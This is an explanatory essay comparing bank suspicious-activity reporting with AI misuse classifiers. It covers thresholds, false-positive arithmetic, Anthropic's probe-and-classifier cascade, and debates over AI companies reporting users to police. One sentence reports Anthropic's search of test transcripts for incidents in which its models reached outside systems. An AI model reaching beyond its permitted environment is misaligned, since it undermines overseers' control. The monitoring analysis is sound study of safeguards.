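# What bank monitoring for suspicious activity teaches about setting AI misuse classifiers

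## How banks and AI companies look for misuse

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look lawful. Criminals often need banks to do it, so governments require banks to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones. In the United States, banks file these suspicious activity reports (SARs) confidentially with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes and administers the anti-money-laundering rules. Many other countries call them suspicious transaction reports.

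Companies that run AI systems now screen conversations in a similar way, looking for users who want help with a weapon, a cyberattack or a planned act of violence. Their main tool is the misuse classifier, a model that scores what users type, or what the AI system writes back, for a defined kind of harm. Banks and AI companies both have to choose thresholds, the scores or dollar values above which a system flags, blocks or reports activity. Lowering a threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false alarms. American banks have been making that choice under the present reporting system since 1996, so people who set thresholds for AI systems have reason to study the results.

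The legal duty grew in stages. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000 and keep records that investigators could follow, according to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. In 1986 Congress made money laundering itself a federal crime and banned "structuring", or splitting up cash to stay below the $10,000 threshold. The Annunzio-Wylie Act of 1992 let the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions, barred banks from telling the customer, and protected them from lawsuits over their reports. The single SAR form came into use on April 1, 1996, under FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996). It replaced a "suspicious" box on the cash report and the criminal referral forms that banks had filed in multiple copies with several agencies. The Patriot Act of 2001 made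 anti-money-laundering programs mandatory and extended the program rules to more kinds of financial business. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, enacted on January 1, 2021, requires the Treasury to publish national priorities and examiners to check how institutions act on them. FinCEN (2026) proposed new program rules in April to carry out that law.

### One cash deposit at a bank

Suppose a customer deposits $9,200 in cash into a personal account. The bank doesn't file a currency transaction report, the routine report on large cash transactions, because the sum is below $10,000. If the customer deposited another $1,000 in cash that day, the bank would have to file one, because banks must add up a customer's cash deposits for the day.

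The bank's monitoring software then checks the transaction, usually not immediately. In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) found that most institutions run the software on daily, weekly or monthly batches of transactions, after the money has moved. Redhead had led strategic intelligence on financial crime at HSBC and conducted 63 interviews for the study. He also found that a small but growing number of financial technology firms check payments in real time and can hold them.

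Most of this software uses rules. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a part of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual for American bank examiners, gives typical rules for cash under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). One rule picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another picks out repeated deposits of about $3,000 that add up to roughly $30,000 over 15 days. The $9,200 deposit matches the first rule, so the software issues an alert, an automatic flag that no person has yet reviewed.

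That $7,000 figure is the alert threshold, and the bank chooses it. FFIEC expects managers to be able to explain their thresholds and to test them periodically. It warns that a bank whose filter flags only cash totals above $10,000 a day will miss customers who stay just under the reporting threshold. Banks can also set different alert thresholds for different groups of customers, so that $9,200 from a salaried employee triggers an alert but the same sum from a restaurant does not. Some systems compare customers' behavior with their own past behavior or with that of similar customers.

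People then review the alerts, and Redhead found three levels of review in the largest institutions. Level 1 analysts, often new graduates in offshore offices, close the obvious false alarms; a former investigator told him the work was "like drinking from a fire hose". Level 2 analysts treat the remaining alerts as cases and look for real grounds for concern, sometimes by asking the customer or another bank for information. Level 3 investigators, many of whom come from the police, the military or intelligence work, search more widely and recommend whether to report. Staff can close a case at any level, and Level 3 can also send it to the team that keeps the customer's file up to date. FFIEC lists inheritances, gifts and property sales among the innocent events that make an account look unusual. An analyst would probably close the case if the $9,200 came from an aunt's estate, but would probably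 keep investigating if the customer had made four such deposits at four branches in one week.

A designated person or committee at the bank makes the final decision on whether to file a SAR, based on the legal standard. The bank must file when a transaction, or a linked series, totals at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of three things: that the money may involve crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation for it.

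This standard combines a dollar threshold with a requirement of suspicion. FinCEN added the $5,000 threshold in 1996 to lighten the burden of reporting, after many banks had asked for a minimum. The dollar threshold accounts for only a modest part of the filtering. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, includes a FinCEN estimate that doubling it would have cut the number of SARs in 2018 by 21%. Doubling the $10,000 threshold for cash reports would have cut those reports by 65%. The rest of the filtering depends on suspicion, which has no numerical threshold. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment", and banks do not have to confirm that a crime took place.

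Regulators addressed this kind of case again in guidance issued in October 2025. A bank has to report possible structuring only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the cash report, according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). On that reading, a deposit just under $10,000 is not enough by itself. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that parts of the examiners' manual conflicted with the guidance, and FFIEC now directs examiners to the guidance on the points it covers.

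If the bank decides to report, it has 30 calendar days to file a SAR, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The period starts when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the software issues the alert. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. Filing does not itself stop a payment, and the bank can keep the account open or close it. The police sometimes ask in writing for an account to stay open so that they can watch it.

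The report then enters FinCEN's database. FinCEN designed the system to give agencies reports quickly and as filed, without sorting them first. By fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could use its search tool, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*, and authorized users ran 63.9 million searches that year, most through systems that federal agencies had linked to the data. Those searches also covered tens of millions of cash reports and other filings, so the total is not a count of SARs that investigators read. An investigator can find a SAR by searching for a name or an account that appears in it. Some agencies also review new filings in their area, and FinCEN analyzes the data itself. It sent about 540 analytical reports to law enforcement and other users in fiscal 2025.

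A case from the system's second year shows the whole sequence working. In October 1997 the security company Loomis Fargo reported the theft of $17 million from its vault in Charlotte, North Carolina. Two days after the theft, associates of a missing employee began depositing large sums of cash in several banks. One of them asked a teller how much she could deposit before the bank had to file a form, and said the money was not from drugs. Her remarks, rather than a dollar threshold, led the teller to file a SAR. A second bank filed another when the same woman arrived with $200,000. FBI agents in Charlotte, who checked new SARs every day, used the reports to trace the money, and prosecutors charged seven accomplices. FinCEN's *1st Review of the Suspicious Activity Reporting System (SARS)* (1998) uses the case to illustrate the value of the reports, so it is hardly a typical one.

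### How many reports banks file

American institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.7 million in fiscal 2024 and 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN released the latest figure on April 16, 2026. Banks, credit unions and other depository institutions filed 2.8 million of the reports, and money services businesses, such as money transmitters, filed another 1.26 million. Filers listed structuring, the suspicion in the example above, as a reason in about 1.25 million SARs.

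In the first 18 months of the system, institutions filed 109,887 SARs, or roughly 6,000 a month. Some of the growth since then reflects a wider duty to file, which FinCEN dates to 2000 for money services businesses, 2002 for casinos and securities brokers, and 2005 for certain insurers. New filers don't account for most of the growth, because depository institutions filed nearly all the early reports and now alone file at almost forty times the early rate. Much of that increase is recent. GAO counted 1.1 million SARs from banks and credit unions in 2019, well under half of the 2025 figure.

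Ten institutions filed about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), so if a few of them change their thresholds, that can alter what American investigators find in the database.

### One conversation with an AI system

A user who asks an AI chatbot how to handle a toxic chemical could be a student, a factory worker or someone planning an attack. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

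A small detector called a probe screens all the traffic. It uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the neural network computes while processing the conversation, to score whether the content looks harmful. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation. If the score stays below an escalation threshold, the user gets an answer. If it is higher, the exchange goes to a more powerful classifier, which examines the user's question and the model's reply together. The system combines this classifier's judgment with the probe's and refuses the request if the result is above a blocking threshold. Otherwise, the user still gets an ordinary answer.

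In this arrangement, which engineers call a cascade, a detector that needs little computing screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. Bank monitoring works in much the same way, with rules doing the first screening and analysts doing the slower review. A needless escalation uses only some extra computing, while a needless block denies the user an answer, so Anthropic can set the escalation threshold low and tolerate many false alarms there. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs.

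Anthropic describes the steps up to the refusal, which deals with a single exchange. An AI company can also look at the account behind it. A reviewer might check whether the blocked question was the only one or one of fifty, and whether earlier conversations suggest that the user is taking a chemistry course or planning to do harm. The company can then ban the user, make a referral (a report to the police or another authority), or both.

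Each of these steps needs its own threshold. The company has to decide how many blocked exchanges, or how serious a single one, should send an account to a reviewer. It also has to decide what evidence justifies a ban, and how serious and imminent a danger must be before it gives a user's name to the police. These decisions are more like a bank's decision to file a SAR than a classifier score, because they concern a person's intentions and draw on more than one event.

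Banks and AI companies act at different stages, which changes who is affected by a mistake. A bank usually lets the money move, has several people review the alert, and sends a confidential report weeks later. Its false alarms mostly create work for its own analysts, and the customer may never hear of them. An AI classifier acts during the conversation, before any person has reviewed it, so a false alarm at the blocking threshold affects the user immediately.

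### Four ways to count errors

Four measures describe how well a screening system works, whether it screens deposits or conversations. The counts below are for a hypothetical system that screens 100,000 cases, 100 of which are real misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misuse | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless | 950 | 98,950 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

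The **base rate** is the share of screened cases that are real misuse (here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%). **Recall** is the share of real misuse that the system flags (50 out of 100, or 50%). The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the system flags (950 out of 99,900, or just under 1%). **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse (50 out of 1,000, or 5%).

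The same 950 mistakes make up 95% of the flags but affect less than 1% of the harmless cases. Banks tend to quote one of these percentages and AI companies the other.

When bankers speak of "95% false positives", they mean a share of alerts. Redhead defines the industry's "false positive rate" as the proportion of alerts that investigators judge to be neither unusual nor suspicious, and puts it between about 70% and 95%. AI laboratories usually report false positives as a share of traffic. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use on one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the earlier system had added refusals on 0.38% of them. Almost all traffic is harmless, so a share of harmless queries is nearly the same as a share of all queries. The 95% and 0.05% figures have different denominators, so their ratio does not show that the AI classifier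 is 1,900 times better.

Redhead also estimates that between 2% and 10% of alerts lead to a report, and that reports amount to less than 0.005% of monitored transactions. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that alerts amount to no more than about 0.25% of transactions, and perhaps less than 0.05%. As a share of all traffic, which is how AI laboratories measure false alarms, the banks' rate is also a fraction of one percent. This estimate is crude, because a single alert can cover many transactions and a payment is not the same unit as a query. But it shows that most of the gap between the two headline numbers comes from the choice of denominator.

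### Three meanings of "false positive"

The denominator is only part of the trouble, because people in this field also use "false positive" for three different events.

In a bank's compliance department, a "false positive" usually means an alert that does not lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). This definition depends on the judgment of the bank's staff, who can be wrong. If an analyst closes an alert on a customer who is laundering money, that alert still counts as a false positive. Even inside banks the term is used loosely, because an alert that leads to no SAR can still prompt investigators to review the customer's file rather than dismiss the alert.

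Critics of the reporting system often focus instead on SARs that no investigator follows up. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which found that about 10% of the reports reaching the Union's financial intelligence units were likely to have immediate investigative value. That figure doesn't show how many of the others were mistaken. An accurate report can go unused because the police have other priorities or too few people, and a report that nobody uses this year may supply missing information in a later case.

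To statisticians, a false positive is a harmless case that the system flagged, and the false-positive rate in the table uses this definition. To count false positives properly, someone has to find out which flagged cases were harmless. A closed alert or an unread suspicious activity report (SAR) doesn't show whether a case was harmless.

Whether a deposit counts as a false positive depends on which definition is used. Suppose the $9,200 came from the sale of a car, but the bank could not reach the customer to ask and filed a SAR that no investigator opened. The bank would count the alert as a success because it led to a report. A critic would count the report as a false positive, and so would a statistician who knew about the car. If the money instead belonged to a drug dealer and an analyst mistakenly closed the alert, the bank would record a false positive even though the software was right.

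## Four views of what the banking record teaches

Few people involved in bank reporting deny that it produces many false alarms. They disagree about the cause and about how much harm the false alarms do, and therefore about what AI companies should copy. Some blame the penalties for missed cases. Others think the information is worth the false alarms. Others expect better software to remove them, and some legal scholars doubt that banks are a good model for AI. Many people hold more than one of these views.

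### Penalties for missed cases produce weak reports

Banks can face large fines for failing to report a money launderer, but none for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, argued that this imbalance can make the reports worthless. Banks are rarely sure whether a transaction is criminal, so heavy fines push them to report weaker suspicions. If they reported every transaction, investigators would learn no more than if they reported none. One of his examples was a false report of money laundering about Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader.

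Takáts, then an economist at Princeton, built a mathematical model of the problem. He thought banks contributed most by judging which transactions matter. Because each extra report makes the others less informative, he proposed lower fines for missed cases and a fee for every report. He wanted to keep some fines because a bank that risked nothing would have no reason to monitor anyone. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues later called the loss of information from excessive reporting, or "crying wolf effect," a "crucial shortcoming" that any anti-money-laundering system has to address.

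Bankers make a similar argument but put more of the blame on government examiners. *Testimony of Greg Baer* (Baer, 2018) was given to the Senate Banking Committee on behalf of the Clearing House Association, which 25 large commercial banks owned. He said that examination "focuses on the SAR that was not filed" rather than the quality of those that were. In his account, examiners hear nothing when a bank helps the police solve a case but take the blame if a corrupt official turns out to be a customer, so their safest course is to demand more alerts and reports. Baer knew of no bank that regulators had punished for filing spurious SARs. He compared the system to a police force that judges officers by how many tickets they write, ignores how serious the offenses were, and is most likely to fire an officer for a ticket not written.

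The Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group for banks with more than $100 billion in American assets, made the same case to a House subcommittee in May 2026. In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) said that penalties for accidental omissions give banks "strong incentives for over-reporting". He singled out the part of the legal standard that covers transactions with no apparent lawful purpose, which he said requires a bank to find an innocent explanation or file a report, so a customer whose reasons are merely unknown ends up in the database. He also said that law enforcement had praised one bank for its work on important cases while examiners criticized its paperwork on the same activity. Court wanted examiners to give banks credit for reports that help investigations, and higher dollar thresholds. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) also complained to FinCEN in June that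 an emphasis on low-value reporting is "baked into" the present thresholds.

FinCEN has moved some way toward this position. Under rules FinCEN (2026) proposed in April, once a bank has properly set up its anti-money-laundering program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. They would also have to consult FinCEN first. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, warned that the proposal could leave examiners unable to respond to a bank whose program looks good on paper but does not work.

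Two Canadian law professors raised related worries about AI after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier without telling the police. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Diab argued that a legal duty to report would give companies "a strong incentive to err on the side of caution". The police would then receive many ambiguous referrals and have to gather the missing context themselves. He also expected people to stop discussing difficult emotions with chatbots if they thought anything they typed could reach the police.

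Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warned against "opening the police-reporting floodgates". He was more concerned about privacy, and about users who might be investigated over something harmless, than about the quality of the reports. Technology companies also carry people's emails, text messages and stored documents, so he feared a reporting duty would spread to almost everything people write. That objection would apply even if the police had time to read every referral. Geist wanted companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they disclose to the authorities.

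### Broad reporting is worth its false alarms

Investigators answer that nobody can tell, when a bank files a report, what it will be useful for. In *Statement of Steven M. D'Antuono* (2018), D'Antuono, who ran the FBI's financial crimes section, wrote on the bureau's behalf that a single filing "could be the key difference" in stopping a criminal or a threat to national security. He told senators at a November 2018 hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Combating Money Laundering and Other Forms of Illicit Finance* (2022), that "we cannot predict" which detail will matter, because the useful part might be a name, an address or an email address rather than the sum of money.

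That remark was about cash reports, which do not depend on suspicion. In his written statement, D'Antuono extended the argument to all the filings, including SARs, and to small sums. He listed low-value filings that had led to investigations and prosecutions, including those of a California man who wired $800 to an Islamic State operative in Turkey and a Maryland man who received $8,700 meant to pay for an attack in the United States. He argued against raising the dollar thresholds because an attack may cost only a few hundred dollars.

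The way the FBI uses the reports strengthens this argument. D'Antuono said that FBI software searches the filings for the names, telephone numbers and email addresses of people under investigation, and emails any matches to the agents on the case. A report that seemed pointless when the bank filed it can match someone who becomes a suspect later. These searches make extra reports less damaging than feared by Takáts, who assumed that the government relies on the banks to pick its targets. The case for extra reports is weaker for the teams of investigators and government attorneys who read individual SARs to decide whether to open new cases, because weak reports can take up their time.

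Baer accepted part of this. He recalled that when banks filed few SARs, someone in law enforcement read each one, whereas investigators now find most of them by searching. He called the change "not necessarily a bad development", but he questioned whether the reports were the best use of the banks' time. Strict enforcement of jaywalking laws would occasionally catch a fugitive, he said, but nobody would consider it a good use of the police. Similarly, a small report may supply the last fact needed in one investigation, but the staff who wrote it might have used that time to uncover the first evidence of a more important crime.

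Guy Ficco, who heads the tax investigators at the IRS, also called the filings "essential puzzle pieces" in a February statement (IRS, 2026). About 12% of the investigations the agency opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing, while almost 89% had a filing about the main subject, which suggests that filings more often add to a case than start one. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) likewise describes the data as useful both for finding new leads and for advancing existing cases. When GAO asked law enforcement agencies about higher dollar thresholds, they generally worried that fewer reports would harm their investigations.

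They can hold this view without defending every report. At the 2018 hearing, both D'Antuono and Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, said they did not want "white noise". Blanco spoke of finding a "sweet spot" and was open to simpler reporting of structuring, but he wanted reformers to explain first how a change would make the country safer.

The government of British Columbia has argued similarly about AI. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, its premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police, according to Geist. By July 2026 the province was planning legal action over OpenAI's failure to notify law enforcement (Strickland, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). It filed the lawsuit in California in September (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).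 That month its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

Diab, who opposes a reporting duty, summarized its supporters' argument that leaving the decision to a profit-making company is too risky, so a company that believes someone may be about to hurt others should have to alert the authorities. This only partly resembles FinCEN's position, because supporters want a warning that the police can act on at once, whereas FinCEN stores reports for searches that may come much later. But both treat a missed warning as worse than a needless report.

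Some commentators would copy the banking system more closely. They propose an independent digital safety commission, staffed by trained threat assessors, that would receive reports from AI companies and decide which to pass to the police. Diab compared it to Canada's Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre, which does this with reports from banks. He thought such a body could reduce over-reporting but would still have to judge people from fragments of conversation.

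### Crude rules cause the false alarms

Many bankers blame their software as well as their examiners. Baer gave two examples of the "crude rules" that most banks buy from a handful of vendors. One flags three cash deposits between $5,000 and $10,000 within three weeks, and the other flags any wire transfer above $1,000 to a high-risk country. Rules like these flag many ordinary customers. Sophisticated criminals can avoid them, because they can buy the software and its rules seldom change. Baer said that if a $1,000 threshold produces few alerts, examiners may tell the bank to lower it to $250 or even zero.

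He expected artificial intelligence to bring "revolutionary change". It would look for anomalies in a bank's own data instead of patterns someone had written down in advance, and it would improve with experience. Criminals would find it harder to evade because each bank's system would behave differently.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, sets out a more detailed program in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. The Group recommends machine learning, either alongside the existing rules or as the main detector. Banks would sort customers by behavior and update the groups continually, rather than rely on fixed categories such as industry. A restaurant that takes in a lot of cash would then look normal next to businesses with similar habits. Banks would also use information that simple rules ignore, such as a customer's device and links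 to other people and companies. The Group expects these changes to make detection more accurate and reduce false positives.

Regulators and legislators have encouraged banks to use AI. Grovetta Gardineer of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told the Senate Banking Committee in 2018 that machine learning might find suspicious activity more reliably and with fewer false alerts. In June 2026 the Republican representatives Hill and Davidson urged FinCEN to let financial institutions adopt AI throughout their programs, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

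Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers refuse far fewer harmless queries than its earlier system did, which is the kind of improvement the bankers hope for. Those figures cover only refusals, so we can only infer that bank monitoring, or the referral of users to the police, could improve as much.

The bankers promise less than the strongest form of this view. Court and the Wolfsberg Group talk about reducing false positives, not removing most of them, and they think regulators stand in the way. Court said banks that adopt new systems have to keep running the old ones in parallel. Baer pointed out that a learning system needs feedback on which of its reports were right, and that banks seldom get it. The Wolfsberg Group adds that a new model will probably be ineffective if it has to catch everything the old rules caught, a policy the group calls "no SAR left behind". On that account,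 better software helps only if regulators also allow banks to miss some cases, which brings the argument back to penalties.

### Banks are the wrong model for AI

Diab, Lior and Geist each argue only part of a more skeptical view. Canadian law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, doctors to report suspected child abuse, and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material on their systems. Diab, the most direct of the three, wrote that AI companies are "not in a similar position" because they would have to interpret language and predict what someone will do. People use violent language with chatbots when they write crime novels, play games or vent their anger. A professional assessing a threat would want to know about the person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, but an AI company usually has only the conversation.

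Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, starts from the duties of therapists instead. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They concluded that he needed to be confined and notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her, and her parents sued. The California Supreme Court set out the Tarasoff rule in the case. When a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

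California wrote the principle into statute in 1985. Therapists there can now meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four that do neither.

Under the Tarasoff rule, a therapist must act only on a serious danger to an identifiable person, whereas a bank must report a suspicion even if it can point to no victim. Therapists also have a strong reason not to warn too readily, because a warning breaks patient confidentiality. Banks have no comparable restraint, since the law protects them from lawsuits over their reports. Lior treats the weaker confidentiality between AI companies and their users as an argument for a duty to warn. But an AI company would then also have less reason than a therapist to hold back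 in a doubtful case, so a Tarasoff rule for AI might produce some of the over-reporting seen in banks.

Lior recognizes several other difficulties. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and with millions of users there would probably be many false positives. Many threatening conversations name no victim. A broad duty could encourage companies to watch their users more closely, or to stop monitoring altogether so they could claim ignorance. Lior therefore favors a narrow duty, centered on conversations that automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. Diab shares the doubts about prediction but opposes such a duty. He would have governments negotiate voluntary standards with the companies, with help from the police and mental-health professionals.

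Another difference is that an AI company can often refuse to help. Geist distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may tell people, which can include blocking whole topics, from rules that make companies monitor and report users. Lior mentions restricting a user's access as one way to meet a duty to protect, and cites *Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful-death lawsuit filed in March 2026. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it.

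Blocking works best when the answer itself is what the user needs to do harm, as with instructions for making a weapon. The company can then prevent the harm without deciding whether the user is a criminal or a student, or giving anyone's name to the police. Blocking does much less about a user who reveals a plan to shoot people and wants nothing from the chatbot. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that banks could also practice prevention, by using what they learn from their most valuable reports to stop some criminal payments before the money moves.

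### Questions that divide the four views

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions.

- How rare is misuse? If only a tiny share of conversations are dangerous, even an accurate classifier may flag mostly harmless people. False alarms would then persist whatever happened to the penalties or the rules.
- Are better models enough? The Wolfsberg Group expects real gains from them. Diab's objection is that the decisive facts, such as whether a user owns a gun, are often missing from the conversation, and a better model cannot read what is not there.
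- Who bears the cost of each error? Baer counts the hours that bank staff spend on useless reports, D'Antuono the attack that nobody prevents, and Geist the innocent user who has to deal with the police. Each would set a different threshold for the same detector.
- What do penalties do to reports? Takáts and Transparency International U.S. could both be right, since he agrees that banks need some threat of a fine. They differ over whether American penalties are already too heavy.
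- Does anyone learn the outcome? At the 2018 hearing Senator Pat Toomey asked how many investigations and prosecutions had come from cash reports of between $10,000 and $30,000. He said that even a $100 threshold would eventually catch somebody, so individual success stories did not persuade him. D'Antuono and Blanco replied that their agencies did not keep such data.
- How alike are banks and AI companies? The answer may be different for reporting a user than for blocking an answer.

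## What rare misuse does to the accuracy of alerts

When misuse is rare, most flags land on harmless people even if the detector seldom makes a mistake. Three of the measures defined earlier are enough to work out the size of the effect: the base rate (written π here), the recall r and the false-positive rate f. A share π of all cases is misuse, and the system flags a share r of it, so correct flags make up πr of everything the system screens. The other 1 − π is harmless, and the system flags a share f of that, which adds (1 − π)f in false alarms. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives precision:

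precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In the earlier table of 100,000 cases, π was 0.1%, r was 50% and f was about 0.95%, which gives a precision of 5%. If misuse became ten times rarer, the system would raise almost the same number of false alarms but only a tenth as many correct flags, and precision would fall to about 0.5%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate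 fallacy.

He then imagined a small network that produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million. If a detector caught every trace and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be right. Cutting its recall to 70% would lower that figure only to 58%, whereas keeping full recall but raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%.

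Axelsson had to assume these numbers, because figures on real break-ins were hard to get. His evidence about how people respond to alarms was indirect, since it came from research on industrial plant control. He inferred that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false, and would learn to ignore it even if they had time to check every alarm.

When misuse is rare, the unflagged cases are also a poor test of a detector, because nearly all of them would be harmless even if it never flagged anything.

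### Ten million exchanges

A hypothetical AI company screens 10 million exchanges, 100 of which are misuse, and its classifier catches 90 of the 100. Its false-positive rate, f, is either 0.38%, the refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), or 0.05%, the refusal rate in the newer system's paper. Both figures are shares of traffic and may include some correct refusals, so they only approximate f.

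At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the classifier raises about 38,000 false flags alongside its 90 correct ones, and precision is 0.24%. At 0.05%, it raises about 5,000 false flags, and precision is 1.8%. A reviewer would then open about 57 flagged exchanges to find one case of misuse, instead of about 420, but 98% of the flags would still be wrong. Catching all 100 cases at this lower rate would raise precision only to 2%. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 111,000 harmless exchanges.

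These results depend heavily on the assumed base rate. The table gives the precision of the same classifier, with 90% recall, when misuse is more common.

| Base rate | Precision at f = 0.38% | Precision at f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.24% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | 64% |

A company therefore cannot learn its precision from laboratory tests alone, because test sets usually contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which compares commercial misuse detectors with general-purpose language models, used 990 direct prompts split equally between benign, borderline and harmful. On the benign and harmful prompts, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 95%. If one exchange in 100,000 were misuse, only about one in 5,600 of the same detector's flags would be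 right. The benchmark's score avoids this problem because it combines detection rates with the false-positive rate, neither of which depends on how many harmful prompts the test contains. But a company still needs a base rate to estimate its workload from those figures.

### Adding another review

A company can send the flagged exchanges to a reviewer, as banks do. Suppose the reviewer recognizes 90% of the misuse and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless exchanges. The reviewer would then confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and 50 of the 5,000 false ones. Precision would rise from 1.8% to 62%, while the share of all misuse caught would fall from 90% to 81%.

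Odds make it easier to see why the gain is so large. A flag multiplies the odds that an exchange is misuse by r/f. Before any screening, the odds are 1 to 99,999. The classifier multiplies them by 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800, and the reviewer multiplies them again by 0.9/0.01, or 90, which gives odds of 81 to 50.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. The reviewer's 1% error rate probably doesn't hold for the exchanges the classifier wrongly flagged, because those are the harmless ones that look most like misuse, such as a toxicologist's detailed questions about nerve agents. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of them, 1,000 false flags would remain and precision would be about 7%.

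*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Anthropic's newer system, gives figures that suggest how strongly classifiers' errors can overlap. One system ran a single classifier on all traffic and refused 0.038% of it. Another first screened all traffic with a classifier that used less computing, and passed only about 10% to a second classifier. If the two classifiers' judgments had been independent, refusals should have fallen roughly tenfold, but they fell only to 0.036%. The comparison is rough, because the two systems were built on different Claude models and correct refusals should survive both checks anyway. The researchers also added the screening classifier to save computing, not to reduce refusals. Still, the figures are what one would expect if both classifiers flagged the same exchanges.

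The researchers also compared detectors directly on attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Scores from two separate classifiers agreed more closely than scores from a classifier and a probe, which uses the model's internal activations. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. By the same reasoning, human reviewers should help most when they have information the classifier lacked, such as the account's history. A reviewer who only rereads the flagged exchange is more likely to repeat the classifier's mistake.

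When events are very rare, even a selective filter leaves a great deal to review. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in which its own models had reached outside systems during tests. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and again found the four incidents the company already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. This search was for misconduct by AI models rather than by users, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

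### What the banks' figures measure

Nobody knows how many bank customers launder money, so nobody can put real values into the formula for banks. The industry instead counts what happens to alerts and reports. The Bank Policy Institute's 2018 study *Getting to Effectiveness* draws on 2017 figures from 19 of the institute's member banks. That year the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that recorded inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to an inquiry.

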